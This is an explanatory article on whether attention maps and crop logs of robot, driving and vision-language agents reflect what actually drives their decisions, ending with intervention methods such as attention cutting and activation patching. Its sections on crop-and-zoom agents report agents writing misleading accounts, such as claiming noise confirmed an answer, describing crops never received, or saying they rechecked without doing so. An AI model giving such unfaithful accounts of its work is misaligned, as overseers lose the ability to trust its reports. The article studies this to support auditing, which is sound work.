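$$g(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

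Here $\mu$ is the centre, $\Sigma$ describes the shape, and the peak is set to 1 for simplicity. The controller receives the whole reweighted grid, not a sum.

The weight never reaches zero, so the spot isn't a bottleneck, even though it looks like human gaze. Two standard deviations from the centre, the weight is 0.14. A feature with a strength of 5 there enters the controller at 0.68, more than a feature with a strength of 0.5 at the centre, which enters at 0.5. The controller can also learn to amplify features with low weights.

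Lee and colleagues train the gaze module by finding similar pictures that led to different rewards and pushing the module towards whatever distinguishes them. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, learning was 1.17 times as efficient with gaze alone as with no gaze, and 1.87 times as efficient when the gaze had this extra training. With distracting objects on the table, gaze alone did worse than no gaze, and only the version with the extra training solved the task.

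Lee and colleagues say that the gaze also makes the robot's actions easier to explain, but these ablations measure how quickly the robots learn, not whether their actions depend on what is inside the spot. The spot's size is also a poor guide to this, because training penalises spots much larger or smaller than a target size, so a small spot partly reflects the designers' choice. They acknowledge that one spot isn't enough for tasks such as using two hands in different places. A robot that learned such a task with one spot would probably be using information from the dimmed areas.

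### Attention that changes with the reward

An agent's attention also depends on what its training rewards. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini et al., 2026) compares three simulated driving agents with the same architecture and training data. Each agent receives 280 tokens that describe its own car, the nearest road users, the road, traffic lights and ten points along the planned route. It uses attention to collect information from these tokens into sixteen internal vectors.

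| Reward | Success rate | Attention to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for crashes, leaving the road and running red lights | 96.7% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus following the route | 97.3% | 33.5% |
| The same, plus comfort, speed limits and keeping a safe distance | 97.4% | 16.4% |

The three agents drive about equally well but distribute their attention very differently. The researchers suggest checking attention to see whether a reward has had its intended effect, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming attention explains the agents' decisions.

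The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The 7.1% comes from only three scenarios, two of which ended early in crashes, while the other two figures come from 50 scenarios. The 7.1% is also twice the 3.6% that the route would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, even though that agent had no reward for following the route. The attention figures come from only one trained agent per reward. Networks that perform equally well can have different attention, so some of the differences might have appeared between two agents trained with the same reward.

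Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the agent with the safe-distance penalty attends more to other road users even when there is no danger. Its attention was higher than the second agent's in 16 of 26 scenarios, by an average of 151% across those 16. In the other 10 it was equal or lower, and a split of 16 to 10 could easily be chance.

A more solid result is that this agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk of a collision, with an average correlation of 0.29 within a scenario. But this is only a correlation. The researchers also examined only the first stage at which the agent attends to the tokens, so their figures don't cover what it did with the information afterwards.

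### Masking the direct path in a robot model

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pelican-VLA 0.5*, built a bottleneck into a modern vision-language-action model at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. They insert 32 extra tokens between the tokens for the camera images and instruction and those for the robot's movements. A mask then stops the action tokens from attending directly to the images or the instruction. If $i$ is any token on the action side and $j$ any token on the perception side, the rule is

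$$A_{i\to j} = 0$$

where $A$ records whether one token may attend to another. Applying the mask from the start can make training unstable, so the researchers phase it in. After 2,500 training steps it applies a quarter of the time, and from 10,000 steps it always applies. When the finished robot acts, it computes the bottleneck tokens, discards the stored perception tokens, and then works out its movements in ten passes. The camera images therefore can't reach the movements by any direct path.

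This guarantee is stronger than the Waymo network's, but still incomplete. A separate token bypasses the bottleneck and gives the action side the robot's current joint positions. An attention map over the images can't show these, just as it couldn't show the speed input in VAD. The perception tokens also exchange information, as in any transformer, so a bright patch on a bottle may contain information about the table. And although there are only 32 tokens, each is a long vector that the model updates in every layer, so they can hold far more than the 20 numbers in Tang and colleagues' agent.

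In ablations, Ding and colleagues trained versions of the model with the same data and budget, adding one part at a time. Attention to the object the robot had to handle stayed near chance when they added training to predict future images or to match movements to instructions. The model's attention concentrated on the object only when they added the bottleneck tokens. A comparison model without the bottleneck fitted the training movements about as well, but its attention remained diffuse. The bottleneck seems to make the attention maps more readable, though these experiments don't test whether the robot's movements depend on what the maps highlight.

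The maps are also less focused on the object than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers measured overlap as the area shared by the attention and an object, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Region | Overlap after 50,000 steps | Overlap after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and gripper | 0.360 | 0.350 |
| Target object (a bottle) | 0.054 | 0.124 |

Attention shifted towards the bottle during training, but it still overlapped much more with the arm. The two overlap scores aren't directly comparable, because small objects tend to score low. If the attended area were ten times the size of the bottle and covered it completely, the score would be only 0.1.

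Early in training, a version with the matching task shifted its attention from a bowl to a cabinet when the researchers changed the instruction from moving the bowl to opening the cabinet's drawer. This effect faded later in training, which the researchers attribute to recordings whose instructions didn't match what the robot did. In the later model, a bright spot on an object is therefore weaker evidence that the robot has identified the object the instruction refers to.

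After further training on a set of simulated tasks called RoboTwin, the model succeeded in 91.4% of attempts, slightly ahead of the next best model at 90.9%. Before this training, it often reached for the right object but rarely completed the task. Yet its attention maps hardly changed. Their similarity to the earlier maps was 0.93 (1 means identical), and their overlap with the target went from 0.124 to 0.127. As with the steering of the residual stream in STAR, behaviour improved with little visible change in attention, so an observer could not have used these maps to tell whether the robot usually succeeded.

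Ding and colleagues also removed the bottleneck tokens after training and found that the model still attended to the target object to some extent. They take this to suggest that the rest of the network has learned to focus on relevant objects. Because an attention map can look focused even without the bottleneck, an observer has to check the mask itself to confirm that the bottleneck is in place.

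## Whether agents that crop and zoom use what they look at

Many vision-language agents now state where they are looking, so an observer doesn't need a heatmap. The agent receives a picture and a question, writes some reasoning, and requests part of the picture by giving the coordinates of a box. A program cuts out that part, enlarges it and returns it as a new image. The agent can request more crops before it answers. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it called "thinking with images", in April 2025 with its models o3 and o4-mini. Other developers have since trained open models to do the same.

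Cropping can help because models often shrink large images before processing them, which can erase small details. A log of crops also looks a lot like a record of gaze, since the agent moves from one place to another, and it is easy to read as a search for evidence. The log seems more informative than a gaze record because an observer can open the exact image the agent received.

But the full picture stays in the agent's input, so unlike a reader in the moving-window experiments, the agent can still use everything outside the region it requests. If it has already made out a traffic light in the full picture, a crop of the light may add nothing. Researchers therefore have to test whether the crop contributes to the answer.

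### Crops that miss the target

The simplest check is whether the crops contain what the question asks about. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on two open agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, using the 191 questions of V\* Bench and GPT-4o to judge whether each crop showed the object in question. At least one crop showed the object for 57% of the questions DeepEyes answered correctly and 43% of those Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly. For the rest, an observer who opened the crops would find no evidence for the answer, so the agent must have used the full picture or guessed from the options.

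A third agent, Thyme, used the tool in fewer than 10% of the runs that Hou and colleagues inspected. It often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it hadn't requested one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces ViEBench, a benchmark built for this purpose. It has 200 questions, half about perception and half also requiring some reasoning. Annotators drew a box around the smallest area that contains the necessary evidence, which averages less than 0.7% of the picture. An agent counts as having looked in the right region if its crop covers more than half of the box or more than half of the crop lies inside it.

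| Agent and questions | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Wrong region, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, perception | 41% | 3% | 38% | 18% |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Mini-o3, perception | 65% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |

DeepEyes looked in the wrong region for about half of the questions it answered correctly. Mini-o3, another open agent, looked in the right region much more often, but its answers were slightly less accurate. The rule for counting a region as right is loose, because a crop of nearly the whole picture covers the box and so counts.

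These studies check where the agents looked, but not whether the crops affected the answers. An agent could crop the right object and still answer from the full image.

### Three paths from the picture to the answer

An audit from August 2026 tests this by intervention. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, start from a causal graph with three kinds of path to the answer:

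$$(I, Q) \to Y, \qquad T \to O \to Y, \qquad T \to Y$$

$I$ is the picture, $Q$ the question, $T$ the agent's request, $O$ the crop it receives and $Y$ its answer. On the direct path, the agent answers from the full picture. On the path through $O$, the content of the crop affects the answer, as an observer would assume. On the third path, the request itself affects the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, an agent that has written "zoom in on the white handbag" may become more confident that the handbag is white, even if the crop shows a lamp post.

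Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels. At the level of the policy, they compared each agent's accuracy with and without the tool. At the level of the trajectory (one complete run), they replaced every crop with a random part of the same picture, in the same shape, while the agent was working. At the level of the single step, they replaced one crop and measured how the agent's preference among the answers changed. The first two interventions gave these accuracies on V\*:

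| Agent | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |

Access to the tool made no difference to DeepEyes and improved the other agents by 4 to 7 points. This comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came through the crop or through the request, because the tool opens both paths. The audit also covered Thyme, but Thyme requested only about one crop for every ten questions, so replacing its crops could hardly have had an effect.

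### Replacing every crop

Random crops raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered Mini-o3's by 64.2 points. In one run, the researchers gave DeepEyes pure noise in place of a crop of a glove. It wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and answered "rubber", as though the crop had confirmed this.

Mini-o3 often detected that a crop was not the one it had requested, and tried again. Its average number of requests per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12. Wang and colleagues scored a run with no answer as wrong. When they made Mini-o3 answer at the limit, its accuracy was 36.6%, so missing answers account for 13 points of its 64.2-point drop in accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they account for about 43 points of a 61-point drop.

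The rest of the drop still doesn't measure how much evidence the real crops supplied. Without any crops, Mini-o3 was right 82.3% of the time, so real crops improved its accuracy by only 5.5 points. Random crops lowered it by 51 points even when it had to answer, so they must have misled or derailed the agent. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better with black images than with random crops (61.8% against 30.4%). In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the full picture.

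The large drops show that these agents process and respond to their crops, but they don't show that an ordinary correct answer depended on a crop.

In an earlier experiment, the accuracy of two agents seemed to depend much more on their reasoning text than on their crops. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced DeepEyes's crops with noise, and its accuracy on V\* fell by 0.52 points, or one question. When they instead had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into DeepEyes's reasoning text, accuracy fell by 13.09 points. Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy rose by 0.55 points with the noise and fell by 8.20 points with the mistakes.

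This comparison is uneven because noise only removes evidence, while a false statement adds misleading evidence. The researchers also kept the agent's text fixed when they replaced the crops, and that text could already describe what the real crop had shown. If the text includes "the crop shows a white helmet", the agent can still answer "white" without using the image. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the crops during the run, so the agent had already received the wrong image when it wrote the text that followed. DeepEyes's accuracy still didn't fall, so the conclusion holds for that agent.

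### Visual Evidence Gain

The single-step intervention measures what one crop contributes. Wang and colleagues stop the agent at a chosen point, add the marker that normally comes before its answer, and read the probability it gives to each option. They then calculate the gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong one. They do this before the request, after the request with the real crop, and after the same request with an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the picture. If $g$ is the gap, then

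$$\text{Visual Evidence Gain} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{irrelevant}} - g_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose that before requesting a crop, an agent gives "white" a probability of 0.5 and "black" 0.4, a gap of 0.1. The gap grows to 0.8 after the real crop, but to 0.5 after an irrelevant one. The real crop therefore raises the gap by 0.7 and the irrelevant crop by 0.4, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.3. The request is identical in both cases, so subtracting removes its effect.

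In DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with an irrelevant one. The gain from the crop's content was therefore 0.053, so 87% of the apparent benefit of looking did not depend on what the agent looked at. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average increases were 0.200 with the real crop and 0.001 with an irrelevant one, so nearly all of the benefit came from the crop's content.

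Mini-o3's average gain was only 0.063, hardly more than DeepEyes's, although random crops affected the two agents very differently. The difference lies in the distribution of gains, which were close to zero for 81% of DeepEyes's requests and 29% of Mini-o3's. The gain from the most useful request in each run averaged 0.05 for DeepEyes and 0.19 for Mini-o3. On HR-Bench-4K, a second benchmark of very large pictures, DeepEyes's average gain was slightly negative.

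A crop can also mislead an agent. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, its average gain was −0.20, so real crops moved it further from the correct answer than irrelevant ones did. An observer would be right to think the crop influenced the answer in such a run.

The measure covers only the agent's immediate preference among the options, so a crop that shows no evidence but leads the agent to request a better one would score zero. The gain is also close to zero if the agent is already almost certain of the correct answer, since the gap then has little room to rise.

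### Runs whose crops had no effect

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the runs on V\* into four groups. In one group, which they call "Calling Without Looking", the crops don't contribute to the answer. This group contains 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's.

That group consists of runs in which the agent was already nearly certain of the correct answer before its first request, with a gap above 0.95, and others in which no crop raised the gap by even 0.01 more than an irrelevant one did. The audit's figures for first requests imply that near-certain runs make up about 29 of DeepEyes's 72.8 percentage points, 20 of Mini-o3's 34.6 and 65 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 70.7. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore often requests unnecessary crops, but rarely ignores a crop it needs. In some of the remaining runs, a crop pushed the agent towards a wrong answer, so "no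 effect" isn't quite accurate for them.

The logs of all these runs are misleading about where the answer came from. The agent's own text sometimes shows this. In about 58% of these runs, the agent wrote its final answer before it requested a crop, compared with 28% of the runs that Wang and colleagues consider well calibrated.

In the calibrated runs, at least one crop helped and the agent stopped at a sensible point. These runs make up 7.9% of the total for DeepEyes, 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.0% for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues report that they account for most of the accuracy gained from the tool. That result follows partly from the definition, because a run counts as calibrated only if a crop increased the agent's support for the correct answer.

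The last group, "Looking Without Planning", contains runs in which a crop helped but the agent either kept requesting crops after it was nearly certain or used up all its requests. This group made up 9.9% of Mini-o3's runs.

The audit covers only cropping and zooming by open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the full audit on o3 or o4-mini, because these models provide neither the answer-option probabilities that Visual Evidence Gain requires nor a way to replace a crop during a run. The leading commercial agents may use their crops quite differently from the audited models.

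### Agents trained without any crops

If an irrelevant crop helps DeepEyes nearly as much as a real one, something other than the crop's content must be responsible. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent benefits from the text of its request, which specifies where to look and what to look for. They tested this with a method called TextCall, in which an agent learns to request crops as usual but receives only the words "Image output skipped" in place of each one, both in training and in use. The agent still sees the full image.

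They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without returned crops on the same examples, at two scales:

| Training examples | Returned crops | V\* | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | Yes | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| 9,500 | No | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| 65,000 | Yes | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| 65,000 | No | 78.0% | 71.2% |

On average, the agents that never received a crop did at least as well as the others. At the larger scale, they scored 0.52 points lower on V\* (again a single question) and 1.05 points lower on one test of spatial relations. This comparison is stronger evidence than removing crops from a finished agent, which may do worse simply because it has learned to expect them.

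These agents still request crops. One wrote that a rider's helmet "appears white" after receiving only the placeholder. The agent would seem to be searching carefully to an observer who read only its requests, although it never received any of the images. Shao and colleagues recommend the method as a default because it cuts the time per question by 29% to 46%, so developers have a reason to build agents like this.

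The experiment shows that the returned crops weren't necessary, but the evidence that the text of the request carries the benefit is much weaker. To find out which part of the text matters, Shao and colleagues removed the reasoning, the code containing the coordinates, or both from the 9,500 training examples:

| Text kept in training | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | CV-Bench-2D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
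| Reasoning and code | 77.0% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning only | 67.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 66.3% |
| Code only | 64.9% | 65.5% | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Neither | 79.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 71.6% |

Removing either part lowered the average, which seems to support their hypothesis, but the agent trained with neither part did better than the complete version on V\* and nearly as well overall. Shao and colleagues explain that this agent had nothing to learn from the requests, so it answered directly instead. If so, answering directly from the full picture can account for most of the complete version's performance.

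The coordinates don't seem to matter much as information either. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the coordinates between training examples, so that the requests pointed to arbitrary places. Across four benchmarks and three repetitions, the resulting models averaged 78.6%, compared with 78.3% for models trained on correct coordinates. The researchers suggest that having to name a region helps, whether or not it is the right one. But they tested these models without tools, so the result doesn't show how coordinates affect an agent that is making requests.

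It's also unclear whether there was any benefit to explain. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly, scored 80.6% on V\* and averaged 73.9% across the six benchmarks, better than any of the versions in the first table. It scored only 62.8% on V\* when it had to work as an agent with tools, so training seems mainly to have recovered the accuracy lost by switching to the agent format.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found something similar when they tested two models repeatedly during training, with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool, so the models had become better at answering from the full picture. The tool's own effect improved mainly because it caused fewer errors. For example, if an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right without the tool, using it might correct 5 of the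 20 wrong answers but change 8 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 3. If training reduces those 8 new errors to 1, the tool brings a net gain of 4, even though crops correct no more errors than before. An observer who saw only the improved score might conclude that the agent had learned to see more by cropping.

### Claims to look again

Some models write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" without requesting a crop. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests these claims by letting a model reason about a picture, replacing the picture with a similar one that has a different correct answer, and then letting the model continue. The researchers prepared 800 such pairs, including mathematical diagrams and charts.

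The models rarely noticed. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. Models trained to reason at length were nearly three times as vulnerable as ordinary versions. Larger models did no better than small ones, so this weakness doesn't come from small size, though the weakness of crop-and-zoom agents may in part.

A model has no reason to expect a picture to change halfway through, and people miss such changes too. But *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* reports that a user's instruction to look again restored most of the lost accuracy and increased the models' attention to the image, whereas the models' own remarks about checking did not. The instruction may also have hinted that something was wrong. Still, a model that really re-examined the picture after saying it would should have noticed at least some of the changes. It apparently continued from what it had written about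 the first picture. A model's claim to have checked again is therefore poor evidence that it took in anything new.

### Questions that need the crop

One objection is that these benchmarks don't require crops. On V\*, the agents in the audit were right more than 80% of the time without the tool, so crops could do little to improve their accuracy. In *Position* (2026), Yang, Zhu and Huang argue that returned images contribute little to the success of recent methods, but they also call for new benchmarks and more informative visual tools. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) warns that the small effect of removing images in its ablations doesn't mean they are never useful.

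The tool helps more on harder questions. On VisualProbe, another benchmark in the audit, it raised Mini-o3's accuracy from 33.7% to 55.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 36.9% to 48.6%. Improvements this large probably come at least partly from the crops. But when Wang and colleagues adapted Visual Evidence Gain to these questions, which have no fixed options, the typical gain was close to zero even in runs that ended in a correct answer. The gains varied widely, so a minority of crops may account for most of the benefit.

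*VLM-R³* (2025) reports a clearer effect in an agent that inserts image regions into its reasoning. When the researchers kept the regions' coordinates but removed the images, accuracy fell by 12.5% on science questions with diagrams and by 2.8% on a set of university-level questions. The images may have mattered more on the science questions because diagrams are hard to describe fully in words. Shao and colleagues similarly predict that crops will matter when their content can't easily be put into text, but they haven't tested this.

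Models can sometimes answer questions about tiny image details without cropping. Li and colleagues chose such details for ViEBench to force models to zoom in. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no tools, still answered 74% of the perception questions and 58% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 79% and 60% for DeepEyes, which can zoom in. OpenAI's o3 scored 71% and 69% without tools. The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers will be guesses. To show that a question needs a crop, a benchmark's designers have to check that models fail without one.

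### Rewards for relevant crops

Another reply is that developers have been training these agents with the wrong reward. Most use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that are rewarded. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the agent used its crop. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains the unused crops, but to establish it they would need to train otherwise identical agents with different rewards, which they haven't done.

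Hou and colleagues added a reward for relevant crops. During training, a second model receives the question and the crop, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the crop contains useful evidence. The total reward for a run $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r^{\text{acc}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r^{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

where $r^{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer and $r^{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool steps. The weight $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ is smaller than $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$, so that a correct answer still matters most.

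The resulting agent, also called CodeV, gave a correct answer and had a relevant crop on 68.0% of V\* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes and 34.1% for Pixel-Reasoner. Its accuracy was 84.8%, the same as DeepEyes's. On the highest-resolution pictures, it had both a correct answer and a relevant crop only 13.3% of the time, about twice as often as the other two agents.

Making the crops more relevant did not make the answers depend much more on them. When Hou and colleagues masked CodeV's crops, replaced them with noise or other regions, or removed them, its reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of runs, but its answer changed in only 8% to 10%. DeepEyes changed its answer in about 5% of runs, and Pixel-Reasoner in 1% to 4%. CodeV often switched to another line of reasoning and reached the same answer. This is reasonable for an agent that still has the full image, but it makes a relevant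 crop in the log only weak evidence of what determined the answer.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter condition. Their reward requires that a second model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. This creates an incentive to crop the entire picture, so they multiply the reward by a factor that favours small crops:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average crop size in the group}}{\text{crop size in this run}}$$

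Here $r_s$ is 1 if the crops are sufficient and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the correct output format, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The group consists of several attempts at the same question. An attempt that uses half the average number of image tokens therefore receives twice as much reward from this term, provided its crops are sufficient. Without the size factor, the agent learned to request very large crops, sometimes the whole picture.

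With the full reward, the crops were sufficient on 75.9% of V\* questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, whose training method Liu and colleagues had built on. But replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy by only 3.14 points, which could be chance (p = 0.07), while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points. On HR-Bench-4K, replacing the crops with noise raised accuracy by a point.

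Both rewards depend on what the crop contains, not on whether the agent uses it. This may be why they improved the crops much more than they made the answers depend on them. Wang and colleagues suggest using Visual Evidence Gain as a training signal, since it is positive only when the real crop helps more than an irrelevant one, but they have not yet trained an agent this way. Such training would also need a safeguard, because an agent could raise its score by using the full picture less, which would leave more for the crop to add.

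## How to find and close covert channels

To find covert channels, a tester has to intervene on the agent itself, since a more convincing display of attention isn't evidence that less information bypasses it. The order of the tests matters, because a result on one path is hard to interpret until the tester knows which other paths could have carried the same information.

### An audit in four steps

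The tester first lists every path from input to decision. An engineer's diagram is a good start, but it often omits things people don't usually think of as inputs, such as the agent's last action, the order of the patches in a list, or the text the agent has already written.

The tester next bounds how much information each path could carry. A connection that a mask always blocks carries nothing and needs no further test. The tester then intervenes on each remaining path and compares the result with a control, a change that disrupts the agent as much but leaves the information in question intact. Visual Evidence Gain uses such a control by subtracting the effect of an irrelevant crop.

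Suppose a delivery robot must decide at a crossing whether to stop or go. Its controller receives 64 numbers from an attention stage, and a screen shows that stage's weights over the camera image as a map. The controller also receives a memory of 32 numbers from the previous step, the wheel speed as one of 256 levels, and a 64-number summary of the whole image, which bypasses the attention stage on a residual path. If each number has 16 bits, the attention stage and the residual path can each carry up to 1,024 bits, the memory up to 512, and the speed reading up to 8. Choosing between stopping and going takes 1 bit, so capacity alone doesn't rule out any of these paths.

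The tester records one run in which the robot stops at a red light and a matching run in which the light is green and the robot goes. They then copy content from the green run into the red run, one path at a time.

| Path | Test | If the robot now goes | If it still stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Copy in the attention stage's output | What attention collected affects the decision | Another path is enough, or the map is a false display |
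| Memory | Copy in the memory | The robot relies on earlier frames, which the current map omits | Memory isn't necessary by itself |
| Speed input | Set the speed to its value in the green run | The robot stops partly because it has already slowed down | Speed isn't necessary by itself |
| Residual path | Copy in the picture summary | Picture content affects the decision without appearing on the map | The summary isn't necessary by itself |

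As a control, the tester copies in content from a different recording that also has a red light. If the robot also goes in this case, the copying itself has disrupted it.

Suppose the tester has 100 red-light recordings. Substituting green content from the attention stage makes the robot go in 3 of them, substituting green content on the residual path makes it go in 4, and the control makes it go in 2. Substituting both at once makes it go in 91, because the red content on either path alone was enough to make it stop. A null result on one path is therefore a reason to suspect the others, since the robot still responds to the light and the information must be reaching it somehow.

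Four paths have only 15 combinations to test, but 36 attention heads have about 69 billion. Copying in the opposite direction can save much of this work. The tester starts with the green run and inserts red content on one path, and the robot will stop if that path is enough by itself. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the general principle that restoring content in an altered run tests whether it is sufficient, while damaging it in the original run tests whether it was necessary. A tester needs both directions because, if the robot stopped only when two paths both carried red content, inserting it on one of them would change nothing, although both were necessary.

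### Removing the picture

Occlusion requires access only to the picture and the agent's answer, but covered pictures can look unnatural. One remedy is to retrain the network on covered pictures until they are familiar. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restricting the Flow* that this takes a lot of computation. Retraining also produces a different network from the one the tester wanted to audit.

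Removing the whole picture shows what the agent can do with its other inputs. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* with 57 pairs of safety questions. The questions in each pair share a picture and differ in one word. For example, one pair asks whether someone can stand "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. A model got a pair right if it correctly judged one question safe and the other unsafe.

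| Picture supplied | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| None | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Plain grey | 17 | 23 | 12 |
| Another pair's (average) | 16.0 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| A written caption instead | 42 | 38 | 24 |

Random answers would get about 14 pairs right, so most of the scores without the right picture or a caption are close to chance. The two scores of 23 suggest that the wording of some questions reveals the answer. How the picture is removed also matters, since Qwen did better with no picture than with a grey one and InternVL did the reverse.

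These figures don't show how far the models rely on the picture when they have it, or which route its content takes.

### Cutting attention

A tester can separate the routes by leaving the picture intact and blocking attention between chosen positions. Setting the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax makes that attention weight exactly zero, and the softmax redistributes the weight it would have had among the other positions.

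Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that is red in just one of them. They asked the three models whether each picture and a request were safe together, and measured how much the models' preference for "yes" over "no" differed between the two pictures. They then cut connections inside the models, using the pairs that the models had judged correctly.

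| Connection cut | Share of the difference that remained |
|---|---|
| From the final token to the picture | At least 92% |
| From the text after the picture to the picture | 24–56% |
| From the final token to that text | 32–73% |

Attention heatmaps often show the weights from the final token to the picture. The final token is the last position in the input, where the model produces its answer. In these models, such a heatmap would show a connection that the answer hardly depends on, because the text after the picture had already collected the evidence and the final token read it from there.

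*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a similar relay, in which tokens between the question and the answer copy the question's content forward. Cutting the answer's direct connection to the question therefore measures only what that connection adds to the relay. To close a relay, a tester has to cut it earlier. *VLA-Trace* includes such a cut, which stops the image and instruction tokens in the robot-control model π0.5 from attending to each other.

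Information can also survive a cut because the model collected it beforehand. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut a model off from the picture while it was answering, but kept everything it had already computed. This did not lower Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy when it answered counting questions immediately, provided the question tokens had been able to attend to the picture. Cutting the question tokens off from the picture in the earlier layers did lower accuracy.

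When the model reasoned step by step, it did worse if the researchers blocked its access to the picture at the start of the answer. The loss was small if they waited until it had written 64 tokens, by which point it had often written down the colours it needed. Even when the text so far was identical, the effect of blocking access later depended on whether the question tokens had been able to attend to the picture, so an observer who reads only the text can't tell how much the model has already stored.

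### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces the content at a position instead of cutting a connection. The tester runs the model on two inputs, saves some of its internal vectors from one run, and copies them into the other. If $P_s$ and $P_u$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the safe and the unsafe picture, and $\tilde P_u$ is the probability for the unsafe picture after copying, then Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measure

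$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\tilde P_u - P_u}{P_s - P_u}$$

Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 when the light is green and 0.1 when it is red. If copying some vectors from the green run into the red run raises the red probability to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so those vectors account for most of the difference.

In the early and middle layers, image tokens overlapping the altered region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57. The same number of random image tokens gave at most 0.02, and all the image tokens gave 0.79 to 0.90. Some of the evidence about the light was therefore in tokens for other parts of the picture, because the image encoder mixes patches before the language model receives them. An attention map that is bright beside the light could correctly show where the model found the evidence and still mislead a reader. In later layers, first the text after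 the picture and then the final token carried the verdict.

This method also detects rerouting, which a tester can miss by only cutting routes. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) copied text-token vectors from a run with a different picture into Qwen3-VL-4B. With simple drawings, 98% of the model's answers about spatial relations followed the copied vectors, but none of its answers about object identity did. The model normally read the object's identity directly from the image tokens. When the researchers disrupted that direct route, it used the text tokens instead and remained accurate. A tester who only cut the direct route would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use it.

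The route also depended on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues gave the model a list of possible answers, it began to route object identity through the text too, and its accuracy barely changed. The results of an audit with one prompt format may therefore not hold for another.

Patching replaces a vector with one the model has produced, which is less artificial than setting it to zero. *reward-lens* (2026) warns that zeros are outside the normal range by construction. Random noise is also a poor substitute. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added it to the image tokens of unsafe pictures, the verdict changed in only 28 of 66 cases. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption can change the conclusions. Even a patched run can be unnatural, since it may combine image tokens from a red light with text tokens from a green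 one.

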